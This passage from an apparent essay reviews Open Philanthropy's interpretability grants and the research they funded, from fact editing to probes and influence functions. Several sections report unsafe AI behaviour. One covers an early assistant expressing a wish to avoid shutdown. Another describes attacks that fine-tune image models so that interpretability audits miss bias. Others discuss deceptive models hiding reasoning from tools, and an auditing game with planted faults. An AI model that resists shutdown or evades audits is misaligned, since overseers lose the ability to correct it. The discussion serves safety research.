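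Belinkov had studied language models rather than image models. He earned a doctorate at MIT and held research posts at Harvard and MIT before joining the Technion in October 2020. He and Bau were already working together by 2022, when they published a paper on locating and editing facts in GPT models.

Ruth Fong joined Princeton's teaching faculty in 2021, after a doctorate in engineering at Oxford. Her interests include explaining AI models after training and designing models that are interpretable from the start, according to Princeton University's *Ruth Fong*. Designing such models was one of Olah's smaller suggestions.

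The other academics came from fields further from interpretability. Surya Ganguli of Stanford is a physicist who studies both brains and artificial neural networks. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto and Eugene Belilovsky of Concordia University had worked mainly on how to train neural networks. Open Philanthropy gave no affiliation for MacDiarmid or Wang and did not describe their work.

None of the eight may have reverse engineered a circuit before they applied. The first title in Bau's publication list to mention circuits is from 2023, after his first grant. The call therefore seems to have drawn people from neighbouring fields into Olah's subject, or at least paid them to continue work that overlapped with it.

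That is partly to be expected, because in 2021 there were very few Circuits researchers to fund, and most of them had jobs at OpenAI or Anthropic. But without the proposals, nobody outside the funder can tell whether the recipients had planned to take up Olah's approach, as he had expected. Perhaps few people proposed Circuits work, or many did and the funder preferred established academics with other ideas.

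The call was open to anyone, but 20 of the 24 people on the 2022 list were affiliated with an institution. Two of the six interpretability recipients had no affiliation, compared with two of the 18 in other directions. These numbers are too small to show a real difference, though one would be plausible. Olah had studied a network that anyone could download, and someone working alone can examine the weights of a small model without much equipment.

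### More money for Bau's lab

Grants under the call were not renewable, but Bau's lab received three new ones:

- In November 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $562,128 over two years for research on interpreting large language models.
- In September 2023, it added $116,072 so that Sam Marks could join the lab as a postdoctoral researcher, as Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* records.
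- In 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended another $1,095,017 over two years, again for research on large language models.

Together these grants total nearly $1.8 million, not counting the original award, whose size is unknown. The November 2022 grant came only seven months after the first one, when Bau would have owed the funder a single progress report, so it can't have rewarded a finished project. It may have been his share of the joint project that the Technion announced two months later, although neither institution has said so. The 2024 grant is better evidence that the funder liked the results, because by then the funder had seen two years of work and it nearly doubled the amount. The funder published no reasons for any of these decisions.

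The money also paid to train researchers. Marks later became a research scientist at Anthropic, and Aaron Mueller, another postdoctoral researcher from the lab, became a professor at Boston University.

Open Philanthropy was not the only funder of the lab's work after 2022. Since 2024 Bau has also directed the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets researchers study the internals of very large models. The US National Science Foundation is funding it with about $9 million, roughly five times as much as the three later Open Philanthropy grants combined.

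### Interpretability grants outside the call

Open Philanthropy also supported interpretability researchers who were not on the call's list. The largest such grant that is easy to trace was $2,642,273 over four years to EleutherAI, a research group that works on open AI models. Open Philanthropy meant the money to support Nora Belrose and let her hire other researchers. The call normally allowed less than half as much money, for half as long.

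Another $1 million over two years went to Harvard for work led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas. Bau had been a postdoctoral researcher in Wattenberg's lab. Open Philanthropy described the Harvard work as a study of how far language models have developed internal models of the user and of themselves. That subject is very close to Olah's safety question about people's mental states.

Some of the money went towards teaching. Open Philanthropy recommended $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger, which planned to do research, write free course materials on mechanistic interpretability and run a mentoring programme. Olah had asked only for research projects, but teachers were arguably just as necessary in a field with so few trained people.

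The smaller grants were more varied. Open Philanthropy gave Neel Nanda $70,000 for independent research. He later led the study of the network that adds, but Open Philanthropy did not say whether its grant supported that work. In December 2022, it gave $50,000 to FAR AI, a safety research organisation, for interpretability work with Alex Tamkin, an Open Philanthropy AI fellow. Open Philanthropy later added $100,000 for Tamkin to develop a more interpretable alternative to the transformer, which fits Olah's idea of building models that are easier to read.

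Leap Labs received $230,000 for interpretability methods that don't depend on a particular kind of model. The funder relied mainly on an outside technical expert's advice, according to a copy of the grant description in Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research*.

These seven grants total about $4.8 million, almost the same as the rough estimate of $4.7 million for interpretability under the call. Bau's three later grants bring the total to about $6.6 million. The comparison is loose, because the later grants cover more years and the estimate for the call could be wrong by millions. Still, the call probably accounted for less than half of the money Open Philanthropy gave to these interpretability researchers.

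## What did the funded researchers find?

The funded researchers learned more about where language models store information than about the algorithms that use it. Bau, Belinkov and their colleagues changed individual facts in a model by editing the weights of one layer, and found that a model's activations sometimes encode the right answer even when its output is wrong. Starting in 2024, they also published step-by-step accounts of how language models do certain tasks, which is closer to what Olah had asked for.

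The findings most clearly linked to the grant money are in four papers by Bau, Belinkov or both that credit Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgements, though the later grants to Bau's lab may have paid for some of that work.

### Finding a stored fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where a language model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The paper first appeared in February 2022, two months before the awards, so it is better evidence of what attracted the funder than of what the grant produced. In a later version, they thank Open Philanthropy for an AI alignment grant.

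Their method, causal tracing, involves running the model three times:

1. They give the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its activations. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. They add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model loses track of which building the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations at one token in one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carried information about the fact.

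The score for each place in the network is

indirect effect = P(Seattle | noise, one place restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Meng and colleagues tried this on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single layer's activations at the last token of the subject's name recovered as much as 8.7 points, nearly half the loss.

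The researchers had expected to find important activations at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, but were surprised to find them at the end of the subject's name as well. There, the layers of neurons had effects of up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention. The researchers suggested that neurons in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention heads later copy this information to the end of the prompt.

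### Rewriting the fact

If that account is right, changing the weights in one of those layers should change the stored fact. Each layer of neurons ends with a grid of weights, W, that turns the neurons' activations, k, into the layer's output, Wk. Meng and colleagues treated W as a lookup table, where k is the key that identifies the subject and Wk is the value, the information stored about the subject.

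To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first find its key, k\*, by averaging the activations at the end of its name over 50 short random contexts. They then search for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" while leaving its idea of what the Space Needle is as unchanged as possible. Finally, they change the weights:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia. Multiplying the new W by k\* gives exactly v\*. The edit is "rank-one" because it adds to W a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

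The edit also affects other subjects. A subject with key k receives this share of the change:

share = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

A key with a share of 0 keeps its old value, and a key with a share of 0.6 gets 60% of the change. An edit that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris could therefore make it place other Seattle landmarks there too. Including C in the formula minimizes the total disturbance to ordinary keys.

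Meng and colleagues tested for this with a new set of false statements, which they tried to insert one at a time. For each one, they checked whether the model preferred the new answer, whether it still did so when they reworded the prompt, and whether it kept the right answers for similar subjects. The results for GPT-2 XL, as percentages of cases, were:

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Also when reworded | Keeps the right answer for similar subjects |
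|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary further training of one layer | 100 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Rank-one edit | 100 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Further training taught the model the new statement but made it less accurate about similar subjects. The rank-one edit caused almost no such loss of accuracy. When the researchers used it to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister, and it didn't describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a doctor. It also wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit.

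The edits work in only one direction. A model that has learned a new location for the Space Needle may still name it as Seattle's most famous landmark, and changing that takes another edit. The original method also handles only one fact at a time. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) reports that a successor called MEMIT can change up to 10,000.

This research comes fairly close to meeting Olah's condition that work should connect parameters to algorithms. The researchers propose what a particular grid of weights does and predict the effect of changing it, which was one of his suggested tests of understanding. But the lookup table doesn't explain what individual neurons do. The researchers also found v\* by automatic search, so they didn't need to know how the model represents Paris.

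### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that successfully editing a fact in one layer doesn't prove the fact was stored there. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gets right, used causal tracing to see which layers mattered for each one, and then edited each fact at several different layers.

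The size of the tracing effect at a layer barely helped predict whether an edit there would succeed, so tracing was a poor guide to where to edit. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, meaning edits were very slightly less successful when the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

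Part of the explanation may be that the edits worked at almost every layer. On average, they achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. This also means that a successful edit at one layer is poor evidence for a theory that the fact was stored there.

Meng and colleagues had found that, averaged over many facts, both tracing and editing favoured the middle layers. Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts and found that many appeared to be stored outside the layers people usually edit. They got similar results with other models, datasets and editing methods.

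They also tried changing the task to find a link between tracing results and editing success. In one version, they added noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, and edited the model to give the right answer anyway. Tracing did then help to predict success, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer would still have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Causal tracing may still be right about where information passes through a network, since an edit elsewhere can also change the model's output. But an auditor who finds where a model keeps a dangerous piece of knowledge may then have to discover by trial and error how to remove it. Olah's comparison with software doesn't capture this difficulty, because a programmer who finds the faulty line usually knows which line to change.

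### Circuits made of readable features

Bau and Belinkov's groups came closest to Olah's approach with *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which built circuits from features found by sparse autoencoders instead of from neurons or attention heads. The paper lists one Open Philanthropy grant to Sam Marks and another shared by Bau and Belinkov. Marks later worked on auditing models at Anthropic.

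The researchers studied Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters. They began with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured how strongly the model preferred "are" to "is". A feature matters if giving it the value it has in the other prompt changes that preference. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects together:

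effect ≈ slope × (activation in the other prompt − activation in this prompt)

The slope measures how much the preference changes for a small increase in the feature's activation. For example, if the slope is 0.5 and the activation would rise from 1 to 3, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 = 1. In practice, the researchers averaged the slope over ten steps between the two activations, because it can change from one step to the next. They kept the features with the largest effects and estimated the connections between them in a similar way.

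To check a circuit, they fixed everything outside it at its average activation and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Using the average avoids the problem Christiano saw in the curve experiment, where setting neurons to zero may have badly disrupted the network. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance at matching verbs to subjects, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

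The comparison makes the features look slightly better than they are, because the circuits also include the autoencoders' error terms. Each error term can contain much that nobody has explained, and removing some of them badly damaged the model. The researchers also left the model's earliest layers out of the test because those layers mostly deal with particular words.

One circuit shows how the model chooses a singular or plural verb after a phrase like "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect that "athlete" is singular. Others detect the start of the clause about the managers and carry the main subject's grammatical number past that clause. A last group makes singular or plural verbs more likely. People can follow this algorithm, but the researchers limited the circuit to 86 features and error terms so that they could label it by hand, and this version accounted for only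 21% of the model's performance.

### Removing a bias without a test for it

Marks and colleagues then used a circuit to repair a model. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could therefore label every training example correctly using gender alone, and nothing in that data could reveal the mistake.

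The researchers found the classifier's circuit, which had 67 features, and read through them one by one. They judged that 55 had nothing to do with a person's profession, such as features that promote words associated with women, and switched them off. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender (50% is ideal) | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
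|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After switching off 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced examples, though it had none to learn from. It also beat a rival method that uses a list of concepts and scored 83.3% on profession. The researchers tried to do the same with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

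It is also the closest any of these projects came to Olah's example of the "nurse" neuron, and to his hope that auditors could catch a fault without a test for it. But the researchers had planted the fault themselves, so they knew it was there. Their task also had a clear standard, since most people can tell whether a feature relates to someone's profession. It would be much harder to decide which features a general-purpose assistant shouldn't use.

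Marks and colleagues also tried to find circuits without anyone choosing a behaviour in advance. They grouped pieces of text by what happened inside the model when it predicted the next word, then automatically found a circuit for each group, producing thousands of circuits. One group of texts, in which the model correctly predicted the word "to", looked like a single behaviour but turned out to involve two separate mechanisms. The procedure fits Olah's wish for methods that find the unexpected, though the researchers had no good way to measure how many of the circuits were right.

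### How a model keeps track of beliefs

Olah had asked how far language models represent the beliefs of the people in a conversation. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, including Bau and Belinkov, studied a simpler version of this question in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), with support from Open Philanthropy and others.

The researchers wrote short stories about two people. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If neither can see what the other is doing, Bob believes there is beer in the bottle but doesn't know what is in the cup. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters, 1,000 times as many as Pythia-70M.

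According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers a question about Carla and the cup roughly as follows:

1. As it reads the story, it tags each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the tags for Carla and the cup next to the tag for the drink.
3. At the end of the question, it has the tags for the person and container in the question. Attention matches these with the tags stored at "coffee" and brings back the drink's tag, "second drink".
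4. Attention then uses that tag to look up the word itself, "coffee".

The researchers call each of the last two steps a lookback. Computer programs often do something similar, storing the address of a piece of data and fetching the data only when it's needed. This method is useful because the model processes the story before the question, and the question determines which details matter.

The most convincing test uses a second story, in which Carla's sentence comes first and the drinks are new, so the answer to the same question is "tea". The researchers copied the model's activations at the last token of this second prompt into the same place in the original prompt. If those activations contained the answer itself, the model should now say "tea". When the researchers copied them at any layer from 34 to 52, the model said "beer", which is the wrong answer for both stories.

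The lookback theory predicts this result. At those layers the activations represent "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. When the researchers copied activations from after layer 56, when the model has already looked up the word, the model output "tea". A vaguer theory, such as that the model somehow represents what Carla believes, would not have predicted "beer".

When the story says that one person can see the other, the model appears to do another lookup that adds what the observed person knows. Prakash and colleagues were less sure how this works, because stories with only two people can't distinguish between some of the possible explanations.

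This is a real algorithm in a large, widely used model, and the researchers found signs of it in two other models and another set of stories. The work does not meet Olah's main condition because the researchers moved activations without deriving the algorithm from the weights. They also used only 80 examples at a time, all of which the model had answered correctly, and every story followed a simple template. It is still unknown whether the model tracks a real user's beliefs in the same way.

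### Signals of truth inside a model

Olah also wanted to know whether a model can produce a statement that it internally represents as false. Belinkov's group came closest to answering this in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024). They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was right. They acknowledge an Open Philanthropy alignment grant among other funding.

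Orgad and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten sets of questions and tasks. Earlier researchers had usually read the activations at the end of the question or the end of the answer. Orgad and colleagues found that the signal of correctness was strongest at the words that decide whether the answer is right. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", that word is "Hartford".

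They scored each method by how often it would rank a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. On general-knowledge questions, one of the models gave these results:

- A probe at the decisive words scored 0.85.
- A probe at the last word of the answer scored 0.71.
- The best method that used only the probabilities of the model's words scored 0.75.
- Asking the model whether its answer was true scored at most 0.74.

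In this case, a white-box method beat simpler ones, but the advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers used a probe on a different kind of task from the one they had trained it on. The probe then rarely did better than the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, except when the two tasks needed similar skills, as with two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models represent truth differently for different skills, rather than having a single internal marker of it.

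To train a probe to detect lies, researchers need examples of right and wrong answers to the kind of question they care about. They won't have these for a problem nobody has anticipated, so a general lie detector would be hard to build this way.

In the most striking experiment, the researchers took questions that the models often got wrong, had a model answer each one 30 times, and picked the answer that the probe rated most likely to be right. This improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried. It added 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of question, including ones where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one. The model kept giving wrong answers even though its activations distinguished them from the right one.

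Orgad and colleagues suggested that this mismatch arises because training rewards a model for predicting likely words, and the most likely word isn't always true. The mismatch therefore doesn't mean that the models were lying. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to produce its answer. On Olah's question, the finding establishes that a model's output and internal state can disagree, but not why.

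Probes don't satisfy his condition about algorithms. They test whether activations contain a property that researchers have already named, which his third condition was also meant to exclude.

### Tracing an answer back to its training data

After Roger Grosse received his award, he, Bae and colleagues studied which training texts contributed most to a given answer from a language model (*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, 2023). They did the work at Anthropic and named no outside funder, so the paper doesn't show what Open Philanthropy's money produced.

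The direct way to measure a text's influence would be to train the model again with an extra copy of it and see what changed. That is far too expensive for a large model. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

influence of text z on answer f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the list of the model's parameters. L is the loss, or how badly the model predicts the text, and ∇L measures how the loss changes as each parameter changes. ∇f measures the same for the logarithm of the answer's probability. H describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves. Where it curves sharply, moving the parameters would quickly raise the average loss, so one more text moves them less.

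Suppose a model has one parameter, with ∇f = 3, H = 4 and ∇L = −2. The influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. If the model learned from a million texts, adding one copy of this text would raise the logarithm of the answer's probability by about 1.5 millionths.

The difficulty is H, which has a row and a column for every parameter, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ numbers for a model with 52 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation that treats the layers as independent and breaks each layer's part of H into much smaller grids. Grosse had helped develop an earlier version in 2015 to speed up training. The new approximation let the researchers study models of up to 52 billion parameters, while the previous record for influence functions was 300 million.

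In one case, an early AI assistant was asked whether it consented to being shut down, and it replied that it would rather keep living and learning. The most influential texts for a model with 810 million parameters only shared words with this reply, such as "continue" and "existing", while those for the model with 52 billion parameters shared its theme. The top text for the larger model was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a crew has to leave behind a ship's computer named Hal, and another was about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

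Grosse and colleagues took this as evidence that the assistant was imitating characters it had read about rather than planning for its own survival. They called the evidence weak because a real ability to plan might come from so many texts that none would stand out. The result still bears on one of the most important safety questions in the request for proposals, and the researchers reached it without having to explain any individual neurons.

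They also found that the order of the text matters a great deal. For a request to translate English into Mandarin, a text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116. When the researchers put the Mandarin first, the influence fell to 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for a text with only the Mandarin. Meng and colleagues had found something similar when they edited facts in a model. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle didn't change its output about Seattle. Results from two different methods therefore suggest that models store associations in one direction.

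Other researchers doubt that influence functions are reliable in large models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested them on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. The researchers attributed this to errors in approximating the Hessian (H), uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the more basic problem that a change in a model's parameters may not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

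The second reason doesn't apply directly to Grosse and colleagues, who studied models before any further training. But they acknowledged that their method has a related limit. It estimates small changes around the finished model, so it would probably miss sudden developments during training, such as the formation of induction heads.

This project is the furthest of them all from Olah's main condition, by design. Grosse and colleagues described reverse engineering as a bottom-up approach and thought it would be "a tall order" for behaviour like this in large models. They worked from the top down instead and hoped the two approaches would eventually meet.

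### Can someone fool the pictures?

Eugene Belilovsky's group tested feature visualisation, a method that the Circuits articles relied on. Researchers often use it to interpret a neuron in an image model by looking at the images that activate the neuron most. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023), Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues asked whether a dishonest developer could change those images without changing what the model does.

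They trained an existing image classifier a little further, to minimise

α × (how much of the old interpretation remains) + (1 − α) × (how much the outputs have changed)

where α sets the balance between the two aims. In one experiment they replaced all the top images for the neurons they showed in a layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, and its accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In another, they imagined a regulator who looks through a biased model's neurons for signs of the bias. They had some success in making the top images look fairer while the model's decisions stayed unfair.

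*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) reports a similar problem with images that researchers generate to activate a neuron. It describes networks built so that these images are unrelated to how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs.

In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) developed an attack that changed both kinds of image at once, and found that circuits were fairly resistant to it. They then designed a second attack that successfully targeted the circuits themselves, by distorting the scores that an automatic method uses to select the weights that belong to a circuit.

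These attacks don't undermine the findings about curve detectors, because nobody had tampered with InceptionV1 and the Circuits group had also examined the weights and rebuilt the circuit by hand. They matter more for an audit of a company's model, where the people who trained it may want it to pass. Christiano had worried that training against an interpretability tool would teach a model to hide things from the tool. Belilovsky's group showed that a small amount of further training can be enough to do this, at least in image classifiers.

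### What kinds of project did the call draw?

Olah had expected most of the funded research to resemble Circuits. Judging by these papers, it was much more varied:

| Kind of project | Research | Does it connect parameters to an algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits and algorithms | Marks and colleagues on sparse feature circuits | Partly: it finds circuits, but of learned features and error terms |
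| | Prakash and colleagues on beliefs | Partly: it finds an algorithm, but in activations rather than weights |
| Locating information | Meng and colleagues on facts | Partly: it assigns a role to one grid of weights |
| | Orgad and colleagues on truthfulness | No |
| Tracing training data | Grosse and colleagues on influence | No: it connects answers to training texts |
| Testing explanation methods | Nanfack and colleagues on feature visualisation | No: it tests evidence that others use to find algorithms |

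Two other recipients were Ruth Fong, who worked on explaining image models through concepts that people recognise, and Surya Ganguli, who worked on how transformers learn from context.

Another project might belong in the first row. In 2022, a researcher named Kevin Wang led a study of a circuit in a small version of GPT-2. The circuit lets the model complete a sentence like "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna", and it is one of the best-known circuits in any language model. The call supported this work if he is the Kevin Wang on the original list of recipients, but the name is common and Open Philanthropy did not identify the recipient any further.

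The academics seem mostly to have applied their own expertise to questions close to Olah's. Bau had edited the rules inside image generators before he helped to edit facts in language models, and Grosse reused mathematics he had developed for training networks. This made the research more diverse than a set of Circuits projects would have been. Some of it, for example, cast doubt on feature visualisation, which the method's inventors might have been slower to do.

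Papers are an imperfect guide to what people proposed, however, and some of these researchers moved towards Olah's approach over time. Bau and Belinkov published their paper on locating facts in 2022, and their papers on feature circuits and beliefs in 2024 and 2025. The feature circuits paper, by Marks and colleagues, needed sparse autoencoders, which nobody had applied to language models in this way when the call closed. New tools therefore probably contributed at least as much to the move as the terms of the grants did.

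## Which goals did the call leave unstated?

Olah stated that the research was meant to help auditors catch safety problems that nobody had anticipated. But applicants didn't have to show that their projects would help an audit, or that reading a network's internals worked better than testing its behaviour. He also set no acceptable rate of missed problems, no budget and no deadline, and he didn't mention that the research might make AI systems more capable. He and others had discussed several of these matters before October 2021, so some of the gaps were visible at the time.

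### Three groups of goals

The goals in the text that Bergal and Beckstead posted for Olah differ in how easily anyone could tell whether researchers had reached them:

| Group | Goals |
|---|---|
| Stated, with a way to recognise success | Fully reverse engineer one modern network |
| Stated, without a measure | Catch unanticipated safety problems; scale to very large models; find a general method for networks of any size; make society more willing to invest in reverse engineering |
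| Absent | Do better than methods that ignore a model's internals; help with a practical task; keep missed problems below some rate; finish within some budget or by some date; settle who audits and what follows from a finding; withstand a model that hides from the tool; avoid speeding up AI capabilities |

Olah gave three definitions of a fully reverse-engineered network, but no comparable definition of a successful audit. Someone could have met all six of his conditions with a finding that no auditor would use, such as a perfect account of how a network detects blurred backgrounds.

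He came closest to asking for something practical in his list of safety questions and in a sentence near the end. In that sentence, he invited other projects that could help people catch unanticipated problems or "guarantee good behavior in unusual contexts". Those projects still had to meet his conditions. And a researcher can explain how a model stores facts without using the explanation for anything.

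### A test that already existed

Two years before the call, Olah's team at OpenAI was already testing its tools on audits. Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, described an "auditing game" that the team used to judge its progress:

1. One researcher secretly changes a trained network. For example, the network might now label any image with both a dog and a cat as a rifle.
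2. A second researcher receives the changed network and some interpretability tools, but may not look at the images it gets wrong.
3. The second researcher has to work out exactly what the first one changed.

The team wanted tools that would catch problems reliably, without anyone having to "get lucky". Olah commented that the post described his views fairly accurately. Daniel Filan reviewed the post about a year later and asked how well the auditors had been doing. Olah did not mention the auditing game in the 2021 text.

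The game would have suited the call because researchers who plant problems in a model know how many there are, so they can calculate what share an audit caught. They can't do this for the unanticipated problems in a real model, because nobody can count them. If auditors found 15 out of 20 planted problems, their catch rate would be 75%, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. Planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones, so this rate might overstate how well the tools work, but people could still use it to compare tools.

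The auditor in the game couldn't look at errors, so a win didn't show that the tools were better than ordinary testing. Someone who ran a few thousand photographs through the network might have found the rifles sooner. In August 2021 Hubinger proposed playing the game with language models and eventually automating the auditor. He wanted auditors to be free to run the model too, so that the game would test whether interpretability tools were useful. His proposal now appears in LessWrong's *AI Auditing*, an index of posts on the subject.

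The comparison matters because Olah argued that reading a network might catch some problems that testing misses. His main example, the analysis of CLIP, showed that reading a network could raise concerns beyond race and gender, but he did not compare this analysis with black-box tests for the same concerns.

Olah did write that "at this stage" he wanted general progress towards understanding networks. The main call also required applicants to explain how their results would reduce the risks it described, and Open Philanthropy said it would examine those explanations critically. Applicants could still meet this requirement with a good argument, without testing whether their method helped anyone.

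A strict audit test would also have excluded useful work. The toy networks that showed how superposition arises would not have helped an auditor in 2021, but researchers needed that idea before they could extract features from large models. Olah could have avoided this by listing the auditing game as another research direction without changing the conditions.

### How many missed problems are too many?

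In his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah described several degrees of success. The best was understanding everything in a powerful system. The next was understanding one part of it well enough to tell whether the system was manipulating people. Below that, tools might catch problems "with some probability", which would sometimes give developers a second chance. Even if auditors missed problems in the final system, the problems they found in earlier systems could show society how common they were.

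The less ambitious the hope, the more the miss rate matters. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of models have a serious hidden fault, and that an audit wrongly raises the alarm about 5% of sound models. If m is the share of faulty models that the audit misses, then for a model that passes,

P(fault | pass) = 0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9 × 0.95)

If m is 0.2, a pass lowers the risk from 10% to 2.3%. If m is 0.8, a pass lowers it only to 8.6%, so the company learns very little from the audit. The phrase "catch unanticipated problems with some probability" describes both audits.

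Nobody could have chosen a sensible target for m in 2021, when researchers could explain only small parts of a network. But Olah could have asked researchers to estimate m for their own methods. He had thought about partial success two months earlier, so he could have noticed this omission at the time.

### Models that hide from the tool

Olah's strongest objection to testing was that a model might behave well on purpose. A sufficiently capable model might also hide its reasoning from interpretability tools. Olah imagined researchers finding the small part of a model responsible for social reasoning, and wrote that any deliberate attempt to mislead people "would turn up here". That is true only if the model does no such reasoning elsewhere.

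Olah knew about this problem. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, he expected audits to help a good deal as long as the AI was not actively trying to deceive the tools. In an earlier article, he and his co-authors had also warned that training a model to look right in an interpretability interface might teach it to fool people. In the main call, Bergal and Beckstead wrote that deceptive systems might pose special challenges because of the "adversarial relationship" between a system and its designers. Yet applicants under interpretability did not have to explain how their methods would handle a deceptive system.

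Christiano gave the best reason for not insisting on this in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a week after the text appeared. He wrote that even if powerful AI could eventually obscure its thoughts, people would learn a huge amount by studying less capable models first. That justifies doing the research, but not trusting an audit that finds no problems in a model that might be able to hide its thoughts. Olah raised this possibility when he mentioned the treacherous turn.

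### Could the research speed up AI?

People who understand how a network works may be able to build a better one. Neither Olah's text nor the main call mentioned this possibility. The application form had a question about how a project would reduce the risk from AI, but none about how it might increase that risk.

Hubinger had asked Olah about this in 2019, and Olah agreed that interpretability would probably speed up AI to some extent. He thought the effect depended on whether people who understood networks could design them better than automated search could. If they could, AI would advance faster, but the field would also move towards deliberate design, which he expected to help alignment significantly. If they couldn't, interpretability would have neither effect but would still be useful for audits. He bet that the benefits would outweigh the harm from faster progress.

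In a comment on evhub's post, he added that deliberate design was so far behind the usual methods that interpretability would help safety well before it sped up AI development. He would have been more cautious if interpretability were already speeding it up.

A commenter called Raemon doubted this, suggesting that perhaps nobody can build general intelligence by blind trial and error, but people with a moderate understanding of their designs can. Those people might understand enough to make a system powerful but too little to make it safe. Hubinger answered that ignorance was not much protection, because evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search. He thought better understanding adds new routes to powerful AI, and that even if some are shorter, they are also easier to make safe. Rohin Shah thought that understanding a system directly helps its builders get it to do what they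 want more often, and that Raemon's worry needed extra assumptions about how far the field had already progressed.

Hubinger and Shah make the stronger case about early research, but Olah's reply depends on a fact that can change. A funder could have asked grantees to report any result that made models more capable. Olah was clearly still thinking about the issue in the summer of 2021, when he told 80,000 Hours that using interpretability to improve networks would be "a bit of a double-edged sword" and that he liked that his own work had generally not made models more capable.

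### Who would act on a finding?

Olah wrote about "auditors" without saying who they were. They might work for the company that built the model, a regulator or an independent firm, and each group would have different access to the model and different reasons to report a fault. In the interview he imagined 1,000 people systematically auditing important networks, and compared them with the many people who analyse internet security.

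The section leaves open what should happen after an auditor finds a problem. In the 2019 account, developers would throw the model away and try again. That may be reasonable for a small network, but it is expensive when the model cost millions to train. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes may also end up selecting one that fools the audit.

A call for technical research need not settle who regulates AI, but what a tool has to do depends on how people intend to respond to the problems it finds. Detecting a problem is enough if they plan to discard the model, but to repair it they also need to know which part to change and what else the change will affect. In the interview, Olah said he knew of cases where interpretability had revealed a concern, but none where it had then helped to fix one. Marks and colleagues later used interpretability to find and remove a gender bias in a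 classifier.

The gap between finding problems and fixing them has lasted. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) writes that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action". He proposes a system that lets experts in fields such as medicine question a model, receive explanations in terms they know, and order specific corrections without needing to understand how the network works.

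### Why Olah resisted a common measure

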